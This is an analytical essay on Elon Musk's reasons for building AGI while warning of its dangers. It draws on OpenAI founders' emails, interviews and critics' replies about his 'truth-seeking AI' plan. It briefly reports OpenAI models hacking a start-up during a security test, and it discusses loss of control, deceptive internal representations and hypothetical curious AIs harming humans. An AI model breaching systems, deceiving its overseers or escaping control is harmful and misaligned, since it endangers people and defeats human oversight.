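# Why Elon Musk builds artificial general intelligence despite warning against it

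## What did Musk warn about, and why did he first help to build AI?

Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Since 2014 he has been one of the best-known people to describe advanced AI as a danger to humanity. In that time he has also helped start two companies that are trying to build it: OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

Both companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a person. Superintelligence, which Musk often calls "digital superintelligence", is AI far more capable than any human. The draft charter that OpenAI's founders sent Musk in April 2018 defined AGI in more economic terms, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable creative work, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. *OpenAI Email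 Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this exchange among founders' messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and through OpenAI's own blog. The record is partial, because litigants selected much of its content and blacked out some passages, but it is the best available of what Musk thought at the time.

The main dates are these:

- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, a London laboratory working towards AGI. In October Musk gives his "demon" warning.
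- December 2015: Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI as a non-profit.
- September 2017: Talks about a for-profit OpenAI, with Musk in charge, break down.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors.
- March 2023: Musk starts xAI, in the same month that he signs a public call for a pause in AI development.
- March 2025: xAI takes over X, formerly Twitter.
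- February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI, which becomes its AI division.

### The warnings

Musk gave his most famous warning in October 2014, at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department. He told the audience, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived as the title of an article for the technology site TechRadar. Musk compared AI developers to the man in the horror story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will hold the demon. He feared that developers would lose control of what they built, even if they meant no harm. He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, and he leaned towards national or international regulation.

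On 11 August 2017, while the United States and North Korea were trading nuclear threats, Musk posted on Twitter that AI was "vastly more risk than North Korea". On 4 September he added that competition between countries for AI superiority was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. His second warning was about race dynamics, in which rivals push each other to move faster and spend less on safety.

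Musk was taking part in the race by then. On the day of the North Korea post, an OpenAI program beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. He emailed his co-founders that evening to say it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI", and called the win "the triggering event".

### Google, DeepMind and Larry Page

Besides loss of control, Musk feared that one company would hold the technology, and for most of the 2010s he had Google in mind. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk tried to talk DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis out of selling to Google, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google bought the laboratory anyway, for about $500 million. Musk later estimated that the purchase left Google with about two-thirds of the world's AI talent.

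Page was a friend, and Musk used to stay at his house, where the two argued about AI safety. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Musk called Page "quite cavalier" about the danger. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted "basically a digital god" as soon as possible, according to Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*. At some point Page called Musk a "speciesist", a term from animal ethics for someone who favours their own species without good reason. Musk's reply, in a later interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, was "Well, what team are you on Larry?" In the same interview he called himself the "prime mover behind OpenAI" and traced the company to these conversations.

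The public knows what Page meant mostly from Musk. Page may have held the serious position that a digital mind could matter as much as a human one, and someone can believe that and still care whether AI is safe. Musk treats these views as opposites. He has kept to his story, though, and repeated it as his case against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

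### The case for OpenAI

The earliest version of the plan in the released emails came from Altman, then president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk answered that this was "probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, with safety as a "first-class requirement" and a foundation owning the technology, and Musk replied "Agree on all".

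This is the participant argument that Musk has used ever since: AGI will come whether or not he helps, so he should take part and try to influence it. Altman may not have been the first to make it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalled many dinners about AI that year, several of them with Musk, and there is no written record of what was said at them.

Musk could have taken part in AI development by working for safety inside an existing laboratory. The reason to start a new one was the counterweight argument, that another laboratory must exist so that no company controls AGI alone. His private messages suggest that he felt this strongly. In February 2016 he put the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought that if it won,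 the world would be stuck with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The founders argued that a second laboratory would make AI safer, rather than just add another dangerous project, if it spread the technology widely. In his draft of the launch statement, from 8 December 2015, Musk promised to disseminate AI as broadly as possible, "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". The published announcement kept the idea and encouraged researchers to share papers and code. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, explained to a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, in wording that Musk approved, that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. The next month, in a reply meant for *The New York Times*, Musk wrote more loosely that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled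 by any one company or person".

Non-profit status was meant to free the laboratory from having to earn a return. It also helped with hiring, because the founders could not match Google's pay but could appeal to candidates with a cause. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment, because the $100 million they had in mind would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. He promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". He also helped to recruit Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, and later called it one of his toughest recruiting battles.

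The openness part drew an objection within a month. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a correspondent, name redacted, who had seen his interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" and thought the approach might increase the risk. Sutskever set out the objection for the others. If AI at some point improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples to build unsafe AI before any balance of equals could form. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, and that the "Open" in the name meant sharing the benefits. He still thought sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment, and Musk replied simply "Yup".

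I would not call this a secret plan, because Brockman told *Wired*'s fact-checker that giving research away might not be best in the longer term. Neither side's argument depends on the plan being secret.

If OpenAI was to keep the science and share only the benefits, the plan now depended on who controlled OpenAI.

### Money, control and Tesla

Musk had doubted the non-profit form from the start. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would "probably" be better. The question came up again in 2017 because of computing costs. That July, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might ultimately take up to $10 billion in hardware. The same month, Brockman reported that Musk now thought the non-profit form "may not be the right one".

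The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company, and the main obstacle was Musk's share of it. On 4 September, the day of his post about a third world war, Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, described him as close to immovable on owning 50 to 60% of the equity. Nine days later, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and his three co-founders would hold the other three seats. This would give him "initial control", but he expected that to "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people. His four seats would then carry 25% of the votes, and he accepted that he should probably lose if everyone else opposed him.

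This plan would have diluted Musk's power only if he allowed it. Each new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment, and Musk would have named four.

Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could create one himself. This turned the counterweight argument on Musk, and the released emails contain no answer to it. He replied within minutes that he had had enough. They could leave or carry on as a non-profit, he said, but he would stop funding them until they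 committed to stay. Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with those doubts.

Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, argued to him that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale. Karpathy added that a laboratory that could not compete but published openly might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it on more machines. He suggested that Tesla serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right", and added that even with Tesla, the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" was small but not zero.

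Little of the 2015 rationale remains in that email except the counterweight. Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out in September that Tesla, as a listed company, had a duty to shareholders that did not fit OpenAI's mission. The others declined, and Musk left the board in February. That December, he said OpenAI had a 0% chance ("Not 1%") of being relevant next to Google without dramatic change.

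OpenAI and Musk interpret this history very differently. In its first public account, in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk agreed a for-profit was necessary, wanted either full control or a merger with Tesla, and left when he got neither. It also said he had donated under $45 million, compared with the roughly $50 million he had claimed and the much larger sum he had offered to cover. In a second post that December, OpenAI (2024) added that he had a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) registered on 15 September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new form.

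Musk maintains that he cared more about the purpose than the legal form, and that his co-founders deceived him. His lawyers argued that he had insisted that any new entity support the non-profit's mission. They quoted Brockman's private notes from November 2017, where he wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI responded with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the September call notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something "essentially philanthropic" that is also a company, and agrees that the non-profit should still exist "in some form". OpenAI also maintains that no one lied to him, because Brockman and Sutskever never accepted his terms.

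The longer extracts support OpenAI on structure, because they clearly show that Musk was willing to have a for-profit. They support it less on candour, because in the same notes Brockman expected that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI also recalls Musk saying that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and talking about his children controlling AGI. These recollections deserve less weight than the emails because they come from a company he was suing.

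### How Musk tells it now

Musk retold the founding of OpenAI in an interview with *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December 2026, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said that he had discussed AI with Page dozens or even hundreds of times, and that they fell out at his birthday party in the Napa Valley, when he told Page that humans had to survive alongside machine consciousness and Page called him a speciesist. By Musk's account, Google had most of the talent, computing power and money, and the man in charge did not seem to care whether humanity survived. So he decided to create OpenAI as Google's opposite, an open-source non-profit. He had given *The Economist* the same motive in July, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), but conceded that the effort may have backfired.

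Musk's fear of Google matches the documents well, but his quarrel with Page at a party is harder to fit in. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, following *The New York Times*, places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in Napa in 2015, whereas Isaacson dates it to 2013. If the *Times* is right, Musk was probably already committed by then, because he had written "Agree on all" to Altman's plan four days before he turned 44 on 28 June. If Isaacson is right, two years passed before Musk acted, and Google bought DeepMind in that time. Years of argument with Page may well have shaped his views, but the party itself seems unlikely to have been what made him act.

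Page's name does not appear in the legible parts of the founders' emails either. The founders discuss DeepMind as the rival and worry about Hassabis. Their stated concern is also a little different from the one in *Tablet*. In 2015 and 2016 Musk wrote about power collecting in too few hands, which would be a problem even if the people holding it cared about humanity. By 2026 he was describing OpenAI as a way to ensure that at least one important laboratory cared about the human future. A laboratory under Musk's control could do that, at least in his eyes, but it would still leave power in too few hands.

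## Why did he start a new AI company after calling for a pause?

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The leading laboratories continued their work without a pause.

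Musk set up xAI in the same month and announced it on 12 July. The timing doesn't settle his motive. He may have wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up, since a six-month halt on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have barely affected xAI, which was only just starting and had no such model. But someone who sincerely wanted a pause and doubted that it would come might have prepared in the same way. His own explanation is the participant argument, which he has repeated for three years with some important changes.

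### Spectator or participant

On the evening of the launch, Musk talked about xAI with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio service. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, he said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but "it doesn't seem like that is realistic", so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

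He gave a fuller explanation two days later, in a second session with xAI's founding team. He said it looked as though AGI was going to happen, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, Fortune). *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries* (Hawley) quotes him as then saying, "As a spectator, one can't do much to influence the outcome." A participant, he said, could create "a competitive alternative that is hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft.

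Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Others will build AGI whether or not Musk does.
2. A spectator has almost no influence on how it turns out.
3. A participant has some.
4. So Musk should take part.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that Musk's influence would do more good than harm, counting any harm from adding another competitor to the race. On 14 July, he expressed that premise as a hope, with the word "hopefully". His remarks on 12 July supported only the claim that AGI is coming anyway, and stated his intention to build it well.

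### Is it true that nobody can stop it?

Musk is surely right that he couldn't have stopped AI by himself. In August 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the global race is a fact and that no individual can call it off alone, at least according to the Chinese translation that 虎嗅网 published. The claim that nobody can stop it, even by acting together, is much stronger, and some of what Musk said in July 2023 counts against it.

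Musk had recently visited China, where he spent much of his time discussing AI safety with senior leaders. He told Khanna and Gallagher that no government wants to be "unseated by a digital superintelligence", and that he thought Beijing would be open to working on an international framework. On 14 July he said that this argument "did resonate" with the Chinese. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, feared that even if Chinese leaders took the warning seriously, it would not slow them down enough, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". Gallagher's view, if correct, would support Musk's first premise, but if Musk was right about China, a negotiated slowdown was less hopeless than the choice between spectator and participant implies.

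The China trip also bears on the second premise, because Musk had no established AGI laboratory when he put his case to the Chinese leadership, and by his own account they listened. Someone with his money and fame could have lobbied for regulation, paid for safety research or kept pressing for a pause, any of which would have made him more than a spectator. He did keep asking for regulation. He told the 14 July audience that some oversight would be "better than nothing". According to a summary of the session that xAI posted, reproduced on the forum page *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he also accepted "a little bit of slowing down" for the sake of safety.

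In Musk's defence, he had just tried to influence AI from outside, through the letter calling for a pause, and its failure was new evidence that outsiders have little influence. But it was only one attempt, and he had founded the company before anyone could know whether the letter would work.

The other builders reason in much the same way. Isaacson, who has interviewed several of them, describes people who feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of an EconTalk episode, *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). When every laboratory carries on because it expects the others to, the belief that none of them can pause is partly self-fulfilling. Musk may still have been right to start a company, because one company staying out would not have ended the race. But a participant who sincerely wants a pause should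 probably use much of his influence to get the others to slow down with him.

### The same choice, retold

In June 2025 Musk spoke at AI Startup School, an event for students and young researchers held in San Francisco by the start-up investor Y Combinator. *Elon Musk*, an online summary of the talk, reports that he admitted he had been a drag on AI because he feared something like *The Terminator*, but then accepted that progress was inevitable and chose to engage fully instead of observing. A machine-made summary from Summify also reports the early hesitation. These are weak sources for his exact words, but they fit what he has said elsewhere.

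His hesitation is harder to reconcile with his career. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and in 2017 he was pressing his colleagues to take the "next step". He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that "for the longest time, I declined to participate in AI", but immediately amended this to "or created OpenAI". At most, he held back from building AGI between leaving OpenAI's board in 2018 and founding xAI in 2023.

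On Joe Rogan's podcast he claimed an even longer history, saying that he had been urging people to slow down AI for "20 plus years". Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk* quotes the argument that followed, which is his clearest statement of the premises about influence. He said that as a spectator "I can't really influence the direction of AI", but that as a participant he could "try to". The result he wanted was a truth-seeking AI "with good values that loves humanity". Here he finally says what he wants the influence for. Without some such aim, the argument would justify anyone in joining the race, though whether truth-seeking would make an AI safe is a separate question.

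### Not wanting to miss it

Musk's safety argument for taking part is that the outcome may be better if he does. He has also given reasons unrelated to the outcome.

At the launch of xAI's model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the speed of progress "a little terrifying".

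Many people who work on AI probably want to see AGI happen too, but that isn't a reason to build it, because a spectator would also see it. Curiosity would favour building only if taking part were more rewarding than watching, and Musk seems to have told Isaacson that it is. In the Chinese translation on TMTPost, he says that being a participant is much more interesting than being a spectator, and that perhaps he can also steer AI in a good direction. 虎嗅网's version of the same answer has "more meaningful" instead, which sounds less like a matter of taste. In both translations, this reason comes before the one about steering AI.

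The order of two clauses in a translated interview is weak evidence about which reason matters more to Musk. But the two reasons could support different decisions. If he learned that xAI had no influence on safety, or a bad one, concern for safety would be a reason to stop, even though the work would still be interesting.

### Pausing, stopping and slowing down

Musk's estimate of the danger has changed less than his attitude to it. On 12 July 2023, he said the chance of a bad outcome was "not 0%", though he thought a good one more likely. In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted that Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time.

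Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked him about the same range in July 2026. According to the summary accompanying the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk still holds to 10 to 20%, but in the exchange itself he neither repeats nor withdraws the figure. He says there is still risk, "it's not zero", and he has come to a "philosophical conclusion to look on the bright side". When Minton Beddoes asks again whether the 10 to 20% still stands, he talks about the heat death of the universe and says the journey matters because "the destination is terrible".

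Minton Beddoes then asked if he would get into one of his own rockets with a 10 to 20% chance of it blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he replied. The "yes" could mean that he would board, or only that he saw her point. Either way, he rejected the comparison, because a passenger can refuse to fly but nobody can opt out of AI. That would be a fair reply from most people, but it is weaker from Musk because he owns one of the companies building AI, and nearly everyone who would bear the risk had no part in the decision.

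In the same interview he went beyond saying that AI can't be stopped. He said that at times he thinks "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance for all". A moment later he repeated his older claim that he couldn't stop it even if he wanted to. GMX's *Elon Musk urges public to 'enjoy the ride' with AI* quotes both that claim and the line about abundance.

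Three years earlier, Musk would have paused AI development. A change in the odds can't easily explain why his position changed, because he already thought in 2023 that things would probably go well. Saying that abundance is the most likely outcome doesn't help much either, because it doesn't explain why AGI should be built now or whether waiting would make it safer.

More charitably, someone could sensibly want a pause but refuse a stop button, because a pause delays the benefits of AI while a stop button might give them up for good. Musk also seems to have come to count on those benefits. In *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, Allen (2026) reported for Axios that Musk told Isaacson his months running DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had shown there was "no way we were gonna solve the deficit from within the government". In TMTPost's translation,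 Musk guesses that digital superintelligence could raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30%, or about $30 trillion a year, and that robots could raise it far more.

If Musk believes AGI will rescue the public finances, he has an ordinary reason to build it. He hardly needs the participant argument, which was for someone who would rather AGI were not coming so fast.

Musk also described the choice differently in the *Economist* interview. In 2023 he had presented it as one between being a spectator with no influence and a participant with some. Now he recounted how OpenAI, which he had meant as a counterweight to Google, led to Anthropic, which he called the current leader, and said that all roads seemed to lead to acceleration. He suggested that one could be sad about that or "join the club", which made joining the more cheerful option rather than the more influential one.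 Just before, he had said that the only thing left to try was to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome", so he still had a safety aim, but he no longer used it to explain why he was taking part.

The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) dates the recording to the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into a start-up during a security test, so Musk's cheerfulness was not a response to that incident.

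By September, Musk was endorsing a slowdown. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). Altman agreed with Amodei in a sentence, and Musk's whole response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026).

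This doesn't flatly contradict what he had said in July, because slowing down is different from stopping. Someone can also want every laboratory to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. But "Dario is right" includes no pace, date or promise about xAI, so it would be a mistake to read much into it. Isaacson's podcast aired on 20 October, but according to ifeng he recorded the conversation on 6 August, five weeks before Amodei's essay. That would mean the podcast was not a retreat from Musk's statement.

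Musk has also made a more concrete, though modest, proposal. He told both *The Economist* and Isaacson that the leading companies should talk regularly and give competitors early access to new models, which in Isaacson's version means a week before release. If a rival found that a model could help someone make a nuclear weapon, for example, the developer would have to fix it before releasing it. This would delay a model's release by about a week and would not slow its training. But Musk can offer this only because he has a laboratory, and it is probably his best example of influence that a spectator would lack.

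### If nobody can control it, does it matter who builds it first?

In August 2026 Musk held his first meeting with the whole staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He reportedly said that AI will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that this is why SpaceX's AI division must build it before other companies do. The Information reported on the meeting, and Landymore (2026) covered that report for Futurism in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

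Landymore thinks this makes "zero sense", because if loss of control is inevitable, it shouldn't matter whether Musk gets there first. He compares Musk to someone who expects everyone to die in a nuclear war anyway and so sets out to build the biggest bomb. He adds that Musk did not even argue, as Anthropic does, that his company is the one to trust with the technology.

The account is second-hand and gives no full quotation, so Musk may have said more. As reported, the objection has a gap because the nuclear comparison works only if losing control means annihilation, which Musk doesn't believe. He thinks humans will probably no longer be in charge within ten years, but that the most likely result is abundance. He usually compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which people don't take orders from but mostly leave alone in their forests. If a world beyond human control could be good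 or terrible, the AI's goals at the time humans lose control could matter enormously, and its builders have some influence over those goals.

Musk made roughly this reply himself to the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said it was hard to imagine humans staying in charge once they had only, say, 1% of all intelligence, but that people could give AI "values that cause intelligence to be propagated into the universe". He wanted humans to be "along for the ride". This is a smaller hope than an AI that loves humanity, but it is enough to answer the charge that his position is incoherent.

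That argument is not enough to justify SpaceX hurrying. The values that builders put in at the start would also have to survive in a system that may become vastly more intelligent than they are and may go on changing itself. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this, and Musk's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help, because chimpanzees didn't design humans. Musk would also need grounds for thinking that his company would choose or instil better values than its rivals. Yet in TMTPost's translation, he tells Isaacson that he met Anthropic's team before supplying them with computing power, and that nobody there set off his "evil detector", which he admits is imprecise. Supplying Anthropic was a strange decision if it mattered very much that SpaceX built AGI first.

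The word "first" raises another problem. If the first company to build superintelligence gains a lasting lead, so that its system's values determine the future, then Musk is trying to create the "unipolar world where one company dominates" that he warned against on 14 July 2023, with his own company on top. If several companies' systems end up sharing power, his could still do some good, but it would matter much less whether it came first. He could say that others will copy an early leader's habits even if it doesn't dominate them, and this may be what he has in mind, but that is more a reason to set a good example than to win.

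If an AI's values matter most when humans lose control of it, mistakes in those values may be impossible to correct afterwards. That is a strong reason to spend longer getting them right, and it supports what Musk said about Amodei in September better than what he reportedly told Cursor's staff in August.

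## Why does he think a truth-seeking AI would be safer?

If an AI's values matter most once humans lose control of it, the choice of those values is important, and Musk wants AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe. He thinks such an AI would choose to keep humanity around, and that at least one leading developer should build it. This claim sets his own laboratory, xAI, apart from its competitors and gives him a reason to prefer it.

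In April 2023, Musk told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". His idea, as Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) summarised it, was that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. In the same interview, he complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct".

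By July the project had become xAI. Fox Business' *Musk tells Twitter users xAI will aim to solve mysteries* reports that Musk said its purpose was to understand the universe, and joked that the mission statement could be "What the hell is really going on?" Hagy reported that Musk told the same audience the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

The claim has barely changed since. In February 2025 he presented the model Grok 3 as a truth-seeking AI, even where the truth clashed with political correctness. At the Grok 4 launch that July, he said the "most important thing is for any AI to be truth-seeking", according to TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*. A year later he gave the same answer in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), but credited it to intuition, or what "my biological neural net tells me".

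### What he thinks is wrong with other models

Musk has both a political and a safety complaint about rival models, and he tends to mix them. His political complaint is that other companies train their chatbots to give acceptable answers instead of true ones. Some of his harshest critics partly agree. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that companies work hard to stop their models from offending anyone, and that this makes the models evasive and perhaps biased.

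Musk argues that a model forced to say what it doesn't believe may "go insane and do terrible things", as he told Patel in February 2026. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to keep them from learning what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. He also told Walter Isaacson, in 虎嗅网's translation, that if developers force a model to accept two contradictory statements as true, the contradiction will drive it mad.

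Musk has reason to worry, because a model that learns to say one thing while representing another internally will be harder to check, and its developers will have taught it the habit. But HAL is fictional, and the story supports another reading at least as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that HAL did what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. A perfectly honest machine could make the same mistake if it were given any badly specified pair of orders. Musk's rule also covers less than he needs it to, because a chatbot isn't lying when it declines to discuss a subject or discusses it tactfully.

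Musk's other argument against the usual approach is the "Waluigi problem", named after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. A model that has learned to play a good character has also learned most of what it needs to play the opposite one, so a small change might make it switch. "If you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi," he said in July 2023. He also asked whose morality a company would be programming. He preferred to give the AI curiosity and let it work out the rest.

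The blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander shares the discomfort about fixing one culture's morality in a machine, but doubts that the Waluigi effect matters much. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when Alexander tried to coax it into praising Hitler, it refused and never flipped into the opposite character. One person's attempts on one chatbot are weak evidence. His second reply is better because it doesn't depend on evidence. If training in a value also creates its opposite, then training in curiosity should create an AI that hates interesting things and would replace cities with moon dust.

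### From curiosity to human survival

Musk gave Patel his longest argument that a truth-seeking AI would keep humans alive. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It also has to care about truth, because it can't understand anything if it is deluded. Its curiosity will extend to where humanity goes next. He said Mars is "kind of boring because it's got a bunch of rocks", while Earth has people on it. Killing everyone would free up material for only slightly more robots, and would lose all the information in humanity's future. Musk called these "only probabilities", but said that trying was better than not trying.

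The point about robots is the most persuasive part of the argument. If keeping humans around took a superintelligence almost no effort, even a slight interest in them might be enough to save them. But it would have to be interested in keeping them alive and free, and curiosity doesn't provide that interest. As Alexander observes, many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might learn what it wanted to know about happy people and move on, as researchers have done with colonies of happy rats. Or it might dissect a few thousand people, work out the principles and run simulations instead.

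Human curiosity isn't very reassuring either. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that people are more curious about conflict than about harmony, at least judging by their fiction. An AI with the same taste might leave people in poverty to see what they do when driven to extremes.

Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks, but a superintelligence could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than humans. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, and that an AI would want variety as well as numbers. Mowshowitz answers that the AI could make the robots different from one another. He adds that an AI maximizing something will compare humanity with every alternative, including ones harder to beat than rocks. Musk's question about where humanity will go would also be easiest to answer if humanity went nowhere.

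Musk could fairly say that none of these critics knows what a superintelligence would find interesting. But he doesn't know either, and that uncertainty is enough to support their objection because his plan depends on the answer.

### The chimpanzees

In 2026, Musk repeatedly compared humans to chimpanzees, and he meant this to be reassuring. In 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*, another Chinese account of the Isaacson interview, he says that a superintelligence probably would not care to rule people, just as people don't bother to micromanage chimpanzees.

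He had used the same comparison years earlier as a warning. In Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that once humans became much more intelligent than other primates, they crowded them into small pockets of land, which is why so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. The chimpanzees' situation has not become more reassuring since then, but Musk now emphasizes the protection humans give them. When Patel objected that humans, despite their curiosity, are not expanding chimpanzees' territory, Musk answered that people have made protected zones for them and chosen not to exterminate them.

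That is right, but people protect chimpanzees largely because some people care what happens to them. Curiosity without that concern has also put chimpanzees in laboratories. In the *Tablet* interview, as translated by 虎嗅网, Musk says that a superintelligence would see alliances and wars between nations the way people see rival chimpanzee tribes, which attack each other savagely and make up a few days later while the observers take notes. This is close to what Alexander feared, because an observer who only takes notes doesn't stop the attacks.

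Musk told *Tablet* that his favourite future is that of Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines are friendly guardians that help humans to flourish. He also thinks that humans should remain as a safety net, because nobody knows yet how robust digital intelligence is. When *The Economist*'s Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared humans would be pet Labradors at best, he replied, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." But Labradors are happy because their owners are fond of them, and the machines in Banks's novels care about people too, so Musk would need to explain why a truth-seeking AI would care about us.

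### Training for truth

Even if Musk is right about what a truth-seeking, curious AI would do, xAI would still have to make one, and developers can't write a goal directly into a model. They reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and many different goals could produce the behaviour they reward. In Alexander's example, an AI that passes every test of curiosity, exploring jungles and sending probes to Neptune, may really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that rewarding a model for seeking truth may not produce one that reliably cares about it.

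Every laboratory has this problem, whatever values it chooses. Alexander thinks Musk's choice makes it worse, because an AI that follows orders can be told to be curious, and told to stop if it starts vivisecting people. If its makers start with curiosity instead, they may be unable to change it later. Musk would reply that nobody will be giving orders to a vastly superior intelligence anyway. He may be right about the distant future, but being able to stop an AI is most useful earlier, while developers are still learning how it behaves.

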